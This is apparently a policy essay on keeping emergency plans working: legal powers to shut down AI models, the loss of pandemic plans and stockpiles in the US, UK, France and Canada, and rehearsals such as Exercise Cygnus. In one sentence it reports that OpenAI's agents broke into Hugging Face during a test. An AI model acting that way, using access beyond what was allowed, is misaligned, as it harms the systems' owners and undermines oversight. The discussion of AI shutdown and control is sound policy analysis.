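The US government took two AI models offline in June 2026 without any law written for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic disputed the danger, though it had a commercial interest in doing so.

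Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the likely basis for the order. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Officials had mostly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

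The government can therefore act within hours if a company cooperates. But an export order only restricts who may use a model. Anthropic could apparently have kept both models running for American staff, so the same order might do nothing to stop a model that was out of control on its developer's own computers.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the episode as improvisation. It also points to a national security memorandum, issued a week before the order, that seeks to prevent companies from disabling, without federal approval, any AI system that American forces rely on. A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a system might need permission to disable it, so the government should name someone who can give that permission at any hour.

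The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security a more direct shutdown power. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could order milder restrictions instead of a shutdown. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it has not become law.

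The text has several gaps:

- It covers only companies that offer the model to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model that only its developer uses might escape.
- The secretary can act only after an incident has happened, and incidents during "structured testing" don't count. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill covers the event that preceded it by days.
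- It sets no time limit for consulting the other two officials.

To stop a copy of a model running in someone else's data center, the government would need legal authority over the data center itself. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but it is unclear whether that covers data centers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that procedure is better suited to a defective product than to an emergency lasting minutes.

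China already has a general emergency system that it can extend to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe its four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that measures to prepare for catastrophic risks are still underdeveloped and that current rules mostly concern content and ordinary security.

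Under Chinese emergency law, higher levels of government generally handle more serious events. This works only if local officials recognize the severity early and feel free to report it. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on television that he had needed authorization before he could release information about the coronavirus. Central authorities closed off the city of 11 million people within hours of deciding to. A system like this may be slow to alert central authorities to an emergency, even if it can act very quickly once they decide what to do.

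### Dividing the authority

Gruetzemacher notes that companies can install automatic circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, but that harsher measures need a national-security approval process. The table shows one way to divide authority on this principle, using invented roles and deadlines.

| Action | Who can order it alone | Who reviews it | If nobody reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
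| Stop a job on the company's own computers | Any of five people on call | Head of security, within a day | The job stays stopped |
| Withdraw a model from customers | Incident director on duty | Chief executive or a named deputy, within 6 hours | The model stays offline |
| Order a company to shut down a model | A named federal official or either of two deputies | Homeland security secretary, within 48 hours | The order lapses |

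Restarting a stopped job should require two people, so that no one can do it alone under pressure from a colleague with a deadline. The authority to cut power or networks across a region should stay with the president or a lawful successor, because a mistake could kill people. If planners do delegate that authority, they can copy Eisenhower's rule that the delegation ends as soon as someone reaches the president.

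Planners should also write the orders in advance, specifically enough for the recipient to carry them out. An order to stop a training run should name the job, the computers it runs on and the command that stops it. On 11 September 2001, air-defense officers had the vice president's order in writing, but no instructions they felt able to give a pilot.

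## Keeping an owner through reorganization and changes of government

A written order is useful only while someone in office knows it exists, and elections and reorganizations keep removing those people. American officers lost track of Desert Crossing within a few years. The White House did much the same with its pandemic playbook, a much better documented case.

### What the playbook contained

Career officials and political appointees on the National Security Council staff wrote the 69-page document during 2016. Diamond and Toosi's *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook* (2020) reports that the writers had watched world leaders mishandle the start of the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic and wanted the next response to go better.

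The National Security Council staff divided the playbook into one part for a disease spreading abroad and another for a disease that threatens the United States directly. In the domestic part, a single human case of a pathogen with pandemic potential, anywhere in the world, starts the "elevated threat" stage, and several confirmed cases start the "credible threat" stage. Later stages begin when the pathogen spreads steadily between people, when American cases exceed a state's resources, and when those cases disrupt essential services.

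For each stage, the plan lists questions, the departments that should answer them and the decisions that follow, with the committee or official responsible. At the credible-threat stage, for example, health officials have to establish whether testing is keeping up and how confident they are that they are finding the cases. White House committees then consider where the money for a response will come from and whether to restrict travel. The plan puts coronaviruses in the first tier of pathogens, alongside new influenza viruses.

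The playbook also allows for a change of president by referring to the existing committee system "or its successor". But its pages on exercises don't name an official who has to keep it current. Departments are supposed to meet regularly through the council and schedule exercises, and no particular person has to call the meetings. Some notes refer readers to "#TRANSBORDER", apparently an internal label for part of the council's staff that would mean little after a reorganization.

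### How it lost its owner

On 13 January 2017, a week before the inauguration, outgoing officials held a tabletop exercise for their successors, who talked through invented crises, including an influenza pandemic. Politico reported in March 2020 that about two-thirds of the incoming officials who attended had since left the administration.

Council staff also briefed the new administration on the playbook. According to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it. Bossert left in April 2018, just after John Bolton became national security adviser. Timothy Ziemer, who ran the council's global health directorate, left in May. Bolton then merged the directorate, which had kept the playbook, into a larger one. Four people in turn led the council's work on pandemics between early 2017 and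 early 2020.

Critics said that Bolton had closed the pandemic office. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate for its first year, replied in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that nobody had dissolved the office. He argued that the council's staff had grown too large and that three directorates with overlapping work (arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health) were stronger as one. ABC News' *'They didn't run the plays'* quotes a senior official who said that no pandemic posts disappeared. Bolton pointed out that the council's health experts had handled the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak in Africa.

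Morrison was probably right that most of the staff and their expertise remained. But the head of the merged directorate had to follow nuclear weapons and missiles as well as disease, so no senior official at the White House worked only on epidemics. Elizabeth Neumann, then at the Department of Homeland Security, saw good arguments for a smaller council but thought it played a critical role in coordinating agencies during a crisis. This does not prove that the merger caused anyone to overlook the playbook. Diamond and Toosi could not establish whether officials had missed it or decided against using it.

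### Had newer plans replaced it?

The Trump administration said it had decided against using the 2016 pandemic playbook. Daily Kos' *Trump team ignored a 2016 pandemic playbook that warned about testing*, which is hostile to the administration, reproduces a council official's reply to Politico. The official called the playbook "quite dated" and said that later biodefense policies had superseded it and that the plan in use was more detailed and a better fit. Another official later told ABC News that staff had consulted the older playbooks and used ideas from them, but gave no example when asked.

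The health department updated its influenza plan in 2017, and the White House published a biodefense strategy in 2018. In *The Federal Response to COVID-19*, law professor Knauer compares the government's actions in the first three months of 2020 with all of these plans and concludes that it largely ignored the newer ones too. Knauer blames a lack of political will rather than bad policy, and adds that nobody can know whether the plans would have worked.

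The loss of an owner can explain why the playbook dropped out of sight. But leaders also disregarded several plans that still had owners, which weakens the idea that the playbook failed because it lost its own. The health department's plans, for example, had an owner in Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, who had been in office since 2017 and stayed throughout 2020.

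Following the playbook would probably have helped somewhat. China had confirmed dozens of cases by mid-January 2020, enough to reach the playbook's credible-threat stage, when committees would have started asking about tests, equipment and money. Politico's reporters went further and wrote that the government should have begun buying protective equipment by late January (quoted in KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House*, 2020). But the playbook question they cite is whether health workers have enough equipment and, if not, whether the national stockpile should release some. The playbook covers buying equipment separately, at a later stage. An official who asked the question in January would have discovered a shortage and then had to find a solution.

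The playbook offered even less help with the decisions that dominated the response. An appendix gives a few lines to school closures, remote working and bans on large gatherings, without saying what should trigger them or who should recommend them. Much of the international section is about helping a country with a weak health system, which suited Ebola in West Africa better than an outbreak in China. So the playbook would probably have given leaders a few weeks' head start on testing and supplies, and only if they wanted to hear the answers.

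### Two quieter losses

Canada lost an outbreak alert system without a change of government. Analysts at the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), part of the federal public health agency, scan news from around the world for signs of outbreaks. They picked up early reports of SARS in 2002. They used to send alerts to subscribers in Canada and abroad largely on their own judgment. In 2018 managers began to require approval from higher up, and by the middle of 2019 the alerts had stopped.

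In March 2021 Canada's Auditor General reported that the network had issued no alert about the new coronavirus. Later that year an independent review panel reported that the network's analysts had spotted the outbreak on 30 December 2019 and included it in the next day's internal report. An alert would probably have added little, since Canadian officials already had the news and WHO was asking China about the outbreak by 1 January. It might have mattered far more in an outbreak that nobody else had noticed. Canada seems to have stopped warning other countries without anyone deciding that it should. Managers added an approval step, and no one was responsible for checking whether alerts still went out.

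Britain lost ministerial oversight of its emergency planning. David Cameron's government set up a committee of ministers in 2010 to oversee planning for civil emergencies, including those without a malicious cause. Oliver Letwin chaired it in Cameron's absence, and Cameron described him as in many ways the resilience minister. When the pandemic began, the 2011 influenza strategy still relied on this committee to oversee national preparations, but Hallett found that it had last met in February 2017 and that the government had formally removed it in July 2019. Katharine Hammond said the committee could have met again if needed, but accepted that the government had in effect abolished it.

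One of the committee's last initiatives was a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board of officials from 14 departments and the devolved governments. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took its staff. The National Audit Office found in 2021 that Hammond's civil emergencies secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to that work. The readiness board did not meet for about a year from November 2018. Some ministers told the inquiry that no-deal planning had also helped by improving medicine supplies and giving civil servants practice in crisis work. That may be true of the response in general, but no-deal planning did not complete the board's own tasks.

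Moving staff to an urgent problem is often sensible, and a no-deal exit, unlike a pandemic, had a date. The mistake was having nobody to notice which work had stopped and decide when to restart it. With the ministers' committee gone, officials had no natural place to report that pandemic work was on hold.

Reorganizing again does not necessarily help. In 2022 the government split Hammond's old secretariat into two units. Hallett found that staff numbers stayed much the same and saw no substantive difference between the old and new arrangements.

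### The office that Congress created

In December 2022, Congress passed a law to try to stop the White House from losing its pandemic staff again. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* provides for an office with a director appointed by the president, up to 25 staff and a seat on the National Security Council. The director must ensure that agencies act on the findings of exercises as far as feasible, and must report to Congress by mid-2024 and every two years after that.

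President Biden opened the office in July 2023, and AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023) names Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, as its first director. By January 2025 it had 18 staff. Friedrichs and his deputy were political appointees and left with Biden. Time reported that several of the 14 career staff were also leaving because they were on temporary assignment from other agencies. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the Trump administration inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June.

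Accounts differ over whether the office ever had a director under Trump. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* says the administration appointed Gerald Parker to lead it. The former leader says Parker held a different post, on the National Security Council, and never ran the office. The former leader was better placed to know but also has a reason to stress the neglect. By both accounts, the office was empty after Parker resigned in July 2025.

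The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Congo, the administration lent it one health department official, Sara Brenner. On 30 November the health secretary chose Brenner as acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear who will run the office now.

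The White House told NOTUS that three of its councils share the work. There is also a reasonable case for moving the work. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that a separate office had divided pandemic planning from the rest of biodefense, which the National Security Council already handled. Morrison defended the 2018 merger on similar grounds. But the Atlantic Council also warns that staff cuts have left fewer officials to deal with biological events, and a merger brings little benefit if one of the teams has no staff.

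Staff turnover may have delayed new rules for research that can make pathogens more dangerous. Trump ordered the rules in 2025, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. A year later they were still unfinished, and a former official blamed constant changes of staff. Disagreement about the rules could also have contributed.

The office had also spent much of its time writing a new playbook. When it closed in 2025, its staff gave the playbook to the National Security Council. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted it, but the official did not know how closely anyone was following it.

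### What each remedy can do

The 2022 law preserved the office but did not keep it staffed. Congress set a maximum of 25 employees but no minimum, and the section creating the office contains no penalty for leaving it empty. The law still helped somewhat, because the administration could reopen the office in 2026 without going back to Congress. A legal duty would be stronger with a minimum staff and a deadline for filling the director's post, though a president who disliked the office could still appoint someone who did little.

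Kadlec's former post in the health department has lasted longer. Congress created it in 2006, and it survived new presidents in 2009, 2017 and 2021. Its holder needs Senate confirmation and has medical staff to train and deploy, so abolishing the post would quickly cause problems for others. A White House office that mainly coordinates others is easier to do without until an emergency. Even the health department post isn't safe, since in March 2025 the health secretary announced a plan to move its functions into the CDC.

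A department can maintain a plan but can't easily give orders to other departments. Cameron told Hallett that a minister whom the prime minister listens to was the right person to oversee emergency planning, because only the prime minister can put the full weight of government behind a decision. A former American official likewise told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need someone to break a tie. It makes sense for a department to own the document and for one named person at the center of government to be responsible for calling everyone together.

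Making a career official the owner helps only if the job is permanent and has some authority. Many of the pandemic office's career staff returned to their home agencies because they were only on loan. Hammond ran the British secretariat for four years under two prime ministers, which gave the work continuity, but she could not make a committee of ministers meet.

Briefing officials only once every four years, at a change of president, can't keep a plan known, because too many of them leave in between. If two-thirds of the people at the January 2017 exercise had left 38 months later, and they left at a steady rate, about 29% of those remaining left each year and half were gone within two years. New senior officials would need a briefing when they arrive, whenever that is, and the plan's owner would have to keep a list of who has had one.

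The weakness of regular reports to a legislature is that the office under scrutiny writes them. The second report from the White House pandemic office was due on 29 June 2026, when the office had no staff. Outsiders are better at finding lapses, but they usually find them late. The *Globe and Mail* revealed in July 2020 that Canada's alerts had stopped, and the agency resumed them within weeks. An auditor who checked each year that the owner's post was filled and the plan had recently been revised could have found the same thing in 2019. That check takes about a day and doesn't require judging the quality of the plan.

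These are single cases, and nobody has compared the remedies systematically, but the cases suggest that different remedies protect against different losses. Briefings and audits can reveal that a plan has been forgotten, but they do little to protect a plan that leaders know about and no longer want. Keeping that kind of plan takes a law with consequences.

### Turnover in AI safety

AI companies reorganize faster than governments do. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within a day of each other, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. John Schulman took over alignment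 research but left for Anthropic that August. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised it on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded a smaller Mission Alignment team.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a plan owner is its head of preparedness, who is in charge of its framework for catastrophic risks. The company moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024. It was advertising the post in December 2025 and filled it in February 2026.

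A team's work can continue after the team is dissolved. OpenAI built its 30-minute alert procedure and 35-second halt after all these changes, which gives some support to its claim that other groups took the work on. Commitments that depended on a particular team are at greater risk. Former staff told *Fortune* in 2024 that the Superalignment team never received its 20%, and once the team was gone, nobody was responsible for asking for it.

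Britain and the United States have kept their AI institutes but changed the institutes' work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and put more weight on crime and national security. The institute kept working on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

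Both governments therefore still have people who can test a dangerous model. But a reserve plan written in 2024 would now have the wrong name for each institute, and perhaps be wrong about what its staff are allowed to do. The American institute's first director also left in February 2025. A developer that relies on either institute in an emergency should confirm every few months who would respond and whether that is still part of their job.

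In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that governments had not acted as it had hoped, that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

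Anthropic has a named official in charge of the policy, and the people who changed it knew exactly what it required, so better briefings would have made no difference. The argument about competitors is strong against a pause of many months but much weaker against a short one. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and stayed in business. Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to brief pauses while giving up the open-ended one.

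The company did at least announce and explain the change, which governments often fail to do when they let a plan lapse. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company can still weaken its plan, but the law makes it harder to do so unnoticed.

Legislators could add a similar rule for vacancies. Suppose the owner of a shutdown plan stays 18 months on average and the company takes three months to find a replacement. The post would be empty 14% of the time (3 ÷ 21). With a deputy who has the same average tenure and replacement time, both posts would be empty at the same time only about 2% of the time, if the two people leave for unrelated reasons. Sutskever and Leike left for related reasons, so the deputy should come from another part of the company and report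 to a different executive.

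## Keeping supplies and staff ready

The owner of a plan can keep it current for years while the supplies it depends on expire and the trained staff leave. In March 2020, American health officials had a workable procedure for sending out masks but few in stock.

### Respirators in the US stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's store of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment for emergencies. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, officials distributed 85 million N95 respirators from the stockpile (fitted masks that block most airborne particles), according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Congress had paid for the protective equipment with emergency money. The manufacturers' trade group, whose members stood to profit, rightly called for immediate restocking, but officials never replaced most of the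 respirators.

The main reason was money. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) puts the stockpile's budget at about $600 million a year and reports that officials gave priority to lifesaving drugs. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, shows that they had little choice. Managers first had to cover buildings, staff and security. They also had to replace expiring drugs that another agency had bought with separate money, so each new treatment for anthrax or smallpox added to their future costs. Meanwhile, the budget fell overall between 2010 and 2017. The interagency group that advised on purchases recommended leaving out protective equipment because hospitals could normally buy it.

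That advice made sense for an emergency in one city, but in a pandemic every hospital wants masks at once. Most American hospitals ordered supplies to arrive just as they needed them, and much of the manufacturing was abroad. The advisory group also did not meet from 2018 to 2020 during a reorganization, so managers relied on a 2016 review of the stockpile.

Between 11 and 24 March 2020, officials sent out about 90% of the stockpiled supplies that were useful against COVID-19, in three shipments that followed their influenza distribution plan. These included about 12 million N95s, one-seventh as many as they had distributed in 2009. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the stockpile had almost no protective equipment left by 8 April. The inspector general judged that staff had distributed the supplies effectively, so a better distribution plan would have made little difference.

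### The ventilators that never arrived

In 2008 the health department's biomedical research agency, BARDA, asked companies to design a cheap portable ventilator that people with little training could use. ProPublica reports that bidders had to show they could make 10,000 in six months and promise to honor government contracts during a pandemic. BARDA chose Newport Medical Instruments, a small California company, and signed a $6.4 million contract in September 2010. The target price was $3,000, compared with about $10,000 for a typical ventilator at the time.

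In May 2012 a larger manufacturer, Covidien, bought Newport for $108 million. Newport's lead designer, Rick Crawford, recalled that Covidien asked him to finish the project without any staff, so he took another job. Covidien asked BARDA for more money, received almost $2 million and then abandoned the project.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes suspicions that this was a "killer acquisition", in which a company buys a rival to stop a competing product. Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, replied that the prototype could not have met the government's specifications or price. According to MassDevice, Medtronic also said that the ventilator lacked the regulatory approval for newborns that the contract required. Covidien's motive remains unproven, and a project with no staff would probably have missed its specifications anyway. BARDA's mistake was to depend on one small company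 without protecting the project from a change of owner.

BARDA tried again, giving Philips a $13.8 million contract. Regulators cleared the design in July 2019, and the department ordered 10,000 ventilators that September at $3,280 each, for delivery by September 2022. At the end of March 2020, the stockpile still had none. Philips was selling more expensive versions of the same machine around the world, and the department did not dispute the company's right to do so.

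Philips argued that mass-producing the stockpile version would first require slow trial runs, and that the real limit was the supply of 650 parts from more than 100 companies. These were good reasons not to switch models during the crisis, but they don't explain why the government had not asked for trial runs the previous autumn, when parts were easier to get.

### How France ran out of masks

France built up its mask stock after 2005, when fear of bird flu led the government to aim for a billion surgical masks and a billion FFP2 respirators, which are similar to N95s. The surgical masks were for patients and the people around them, and the FFP2s were for exposed workers. An inquiry by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, traced what happened to the stock afterward.

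| | FFP2 respirators | Surgical masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 700 million | 1 billion |
| 2016 | 700,000 | 750 million |
| Early 2020 | About 1 million | About 100 million usable |

The FFP2s lasted three to five years. Officials destroyed more than 830 million of them between 2010 and 2016 and bought none after the last deliveries in 2011. The older surgical masks had no expiry date, but a 2014 standard set a limit on bacteria. Officials didn't have the masks tested until 2018, and when samples failed they wrote off all 613 million. Marisol Touraine, the health minister until 2017, pointed out that tests in April 2020 found that masks from the rejected stock still filtered nearly as well as when they were new. Certification rules therefore accounted for some of the loss.

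The stock shrank because masks expired and officials didn't replace them. For FFP2s, the main reason they gave was a change of doctrine. The government's defense and security secretariat stated in a 2013 document that employers were responsible for protecting their workers and should decide whether to stock masks. The health ministry concluded that hospitals should buy their own FFP2s and the state could stop. The inquiry found this reading highly questionable, because the document was mainly for private employers and an expert council had advised in 2011 that the state should keep both kinds of mask.

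The ministry never checked whether employers had bought masks, and self-employed doctors had no employer to buy masks for them. Hospitals could record their masks in a national database but didn't have to. In February 2020, hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

Budget pressure played a larger part in the shortage of surgical masks. In October 2018 Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, placed a firm order for only 50 million replacements, although another 63 million masks would expire in 2019. He later pressed the public health agency to change an expert report that implied a stock of a billion. He wrote that he wanted to avoid rushed decisions that could cause difficulties, including for the budget. The agency removed the passage. The health minister, Agnès Buzyn, did not learn how few masks were left until 24 January 2020.

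But refilling the stock would have been cheap. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) estimate in *Santé publique*, their summary of the inquiry, that restoring it to a billion surgical masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million. After the experience of 2009, even that probably looked wasteful. Didier Houssin, Salomon's predecessor from 2005 to 2011, told the inquiry that governments had more or less abandoned pandemic planning for political as well as financial reasons, after critics said France had overdone it. Officials also had evidence that demand was low, since health workers had used only 48 million of the 180 million FFP2s distributed during H1N1. That was a reason to reconsider the target, but not to let the FFP2 stock fall by 99.9%.

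### The American stockpile since 2025

The United States is now giving states more responsibility. After an executive order in March 2025, the agency that runs the federal stockpile, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), started a program to help state, local and tribal governments build their own stockpiles. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) describes these local stockpiles as the first source of commercially available supplies in an emergency. The federal stockpile concentrates on specialized drugs and provides more supplies when local ones run out.

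States can store supplies closer to patients, and some, such as North Dakota, already have large stocks. But they receive no dedicated federal funding for stockpiling, and a state with a tight budget has the same reason not to stock masks that federal managers had. ASPR's program keeps a federal backup, unlike the French policy on FFP2s, but it could still fail in the same way if nobody counts what the states have.

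ASPR has also addressed some weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) reports that senior members of the interagency advisory group now meet regularly. ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the government put the first drug ingredients into a new reserve at the end of 2025. The government is also working with 14 companies to make more than 30 medicines in the United States. The ingredients will help in an emergency only if factories have the staff and equipment to turn them into medicines.

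### Stock, rotation or spare capacity

Planners can hold a stock, rotate it through normal use or pay for spare production capacity. A stock is available immediately, but they have to keep replacing it. The French estimate of €27 million for about 900 million masks comes to 3 cents each. If masks last five years, keeping a billion in date means replacing 200 million a year, which costs €6 million plus storage and disposal. Deroche and colleagues put the cost of buying a billion during the crisis at €450 million. The difference of €423 million would cover about 70 years of replacements, so, ignoring storage and disposal, the stock saves money if such a shortage happens more than once in 70 years, even without counting the infections it prevents.

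Stored goods can also spoil without anyone noticing in time. *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (Duggan and Morrison, 2026) reports that Canada had lost $20 million in drugs to another freezer failure a year earlier.

Rotation reduces this waste. Hospitals use the oldest masks in their ordinary work, and the stockpile's managers buy new ones to replace them. If hospitals use 100 million masks a year, only the other 100 million in the example expire, and the cost of waste falls to €3 million. The largest stock that planners can rotate without waste is annual use multiplied by shelf life, or 500 million masks here. The method doesn't work for smallpox vaccine, which hospitals hardly ever use. Rotation can also give officials an excuse to shrink a stock. French officials attributed their low stock partly to a switch to rotation, but the Sénat inquiry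 replied that how often a government buys masks doesn't determine how many it keeps.

A government can maintain spare capacity by paying a manufacturer to keep machines and workers available. This saves on storage, but production takes time to start. When French officials asked manufacturers about emergency production in 2018, only one replied. That manufacturer could reach 8.2 million surgical masks a month after 12 weeks, and France could have 15% of them, or about 1.2 million a month. Capacity also shrinks when governments stop buying, as a French official warned in 2012 when the ministry paused its orders for FFP2 masks.

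ASPR (2026) advises manufacturers to plan for trained staff, reliable ingredients and alternative sites, since one flood can stop every production line in a building. Relying on foreign capacity is also risky because governments may supply their own people first. Xavier Bertrand, a former French health minister, recalled his Chinese counterpart telling him that China would do this, and admitted that France would too.

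It usually makes sense to combine a stockpile with reserved production, holding enough stock to last until production starts. If a country needs 40 million masks a week and factories need 12 weeks to start producing them, it should hold 480 million. French officials had planned to use stock for the first wave of a pandemic and reserved production for the second, but then left the stockpile almost empty.

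### What AI reserve plans need

Plans for an AI emergency depend more on people, computers and agreements than on stockpiled supplies. If a government shuts down AI systems that hospitals or power companies rely on, staff have to run those services without them. Some evidence suggests that people lose this ability after working with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop.

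Pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same is true in a power company's control room, operators may remember how to work the switches but struggle to decide which ones to use.

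Staff turnover also reduces the number of people who can work without AI. If 15% of staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job only with AI, after five years fewer than half of the staff will have done it without AI (0.85⁵ ≈ 44%). Managers could maintain the skill by scheduling some ordinary shifts without AI, much as hospitals rotate stockpiled masks through everyday use. They would lose some output on those shifts. They should also keep a current list of who has worked one.

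Direct evidence about the other resources is scarcer, so what follows is mostly inference from the medical cases. Investigators need secure computers to examine a suspect model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, keeping 1,000 chips idle would cost about $17.5 million a year. A developer could save most of that by running low-priority jobs on them, but staff would have to stop the jobs and wipe the machines first, which adds to the lead time. A promise to find computers when they are needed is even less reliable, as the Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI suggests.

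Responders need security clearances, working accounts and permission to enter the data center. A clearance can take months to obtain, so governments should start the process before they need anyone. Responders can also lose access suddenly. During an emergency, an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could remove every foreign member of the response team. The owner of the plan should know which responders would lose access under such an order and have replacements ready.

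Besides agreements with cloud companies, developers and governments need contracts with outside investigators and specialist engineers. The ventilator projects suggest that these contracts should require delivery fast enough for an emergency, give priority over the supplier's other customers, and remain binding if another company buys the supplier. A second supplier costs more, but it protects the plan if the first fails or loses interest, as Covidien did.

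## Rehearsing the plan and acting on what the rehearsal shows

Rehearsals can reveal problems with a contract or a warehouse of masks that looked adequate before an emergency exposes them, but they help only if someone then fixes the problems. British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before COVID-19 but assigned nobody to carry out the recommendations.

The main kinds of exercise reveal different faults.

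| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented crisis in one room | Disputes over who decides, gaps in the law, questions nobody has considered | Whether messages arrive and equipment works |
| Command post | Work from their usual operations centers and send each other messages | Slow approvals, incompatible computer systems, missing contact details | Whether front-line staff can do the work |
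| Full-scale (live) | Carry out some or all of the response with real staff and equipment | Broken equipment, tasks that take longer than planned | Little, but its cost limits how often anyone can run it |

### Cygnus and the unfinished list

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) calls it a command-post exercise. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and elsewhere. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Participants prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

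The Exercise Cygnus report, on a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had little room for them. Many participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of reading the plans.

The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hallett found that when ministers met in February 2017, nobody mentioned the main conclusion. The ministers did ask officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic and taking more radical steps to slow transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up to follow up, left all three out of its work plan.

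By early 2020 officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or updated the 2011 strategy. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government had "taken forward" actions on all 22. Both statements can be true, because officials could have started work on a lesson and still not finished it three years later.

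Losing staff to no-deal preparations explains only part of the board's delay. Katharine Hammond had already warned in August 2017 that the health department was not giving the work enough people, and Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway.

### Alice asked better questions

Exercise Alice was much smaller, a one-day tabletop exercise in February 2016. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, commissioned it after an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in South Korea (Davies, 2016). The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people, and whether Britain should order people into quarantine or ask them to stay at home.

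They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never assigned them. UKHSA (2023), published by the agency that succeeded Public Health England, notes that several actions were outside Public Health England's remit and that Public Health England had published guidance on MERS. Nobody produced the South Korea paper or the quarantine comparison. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian responses sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

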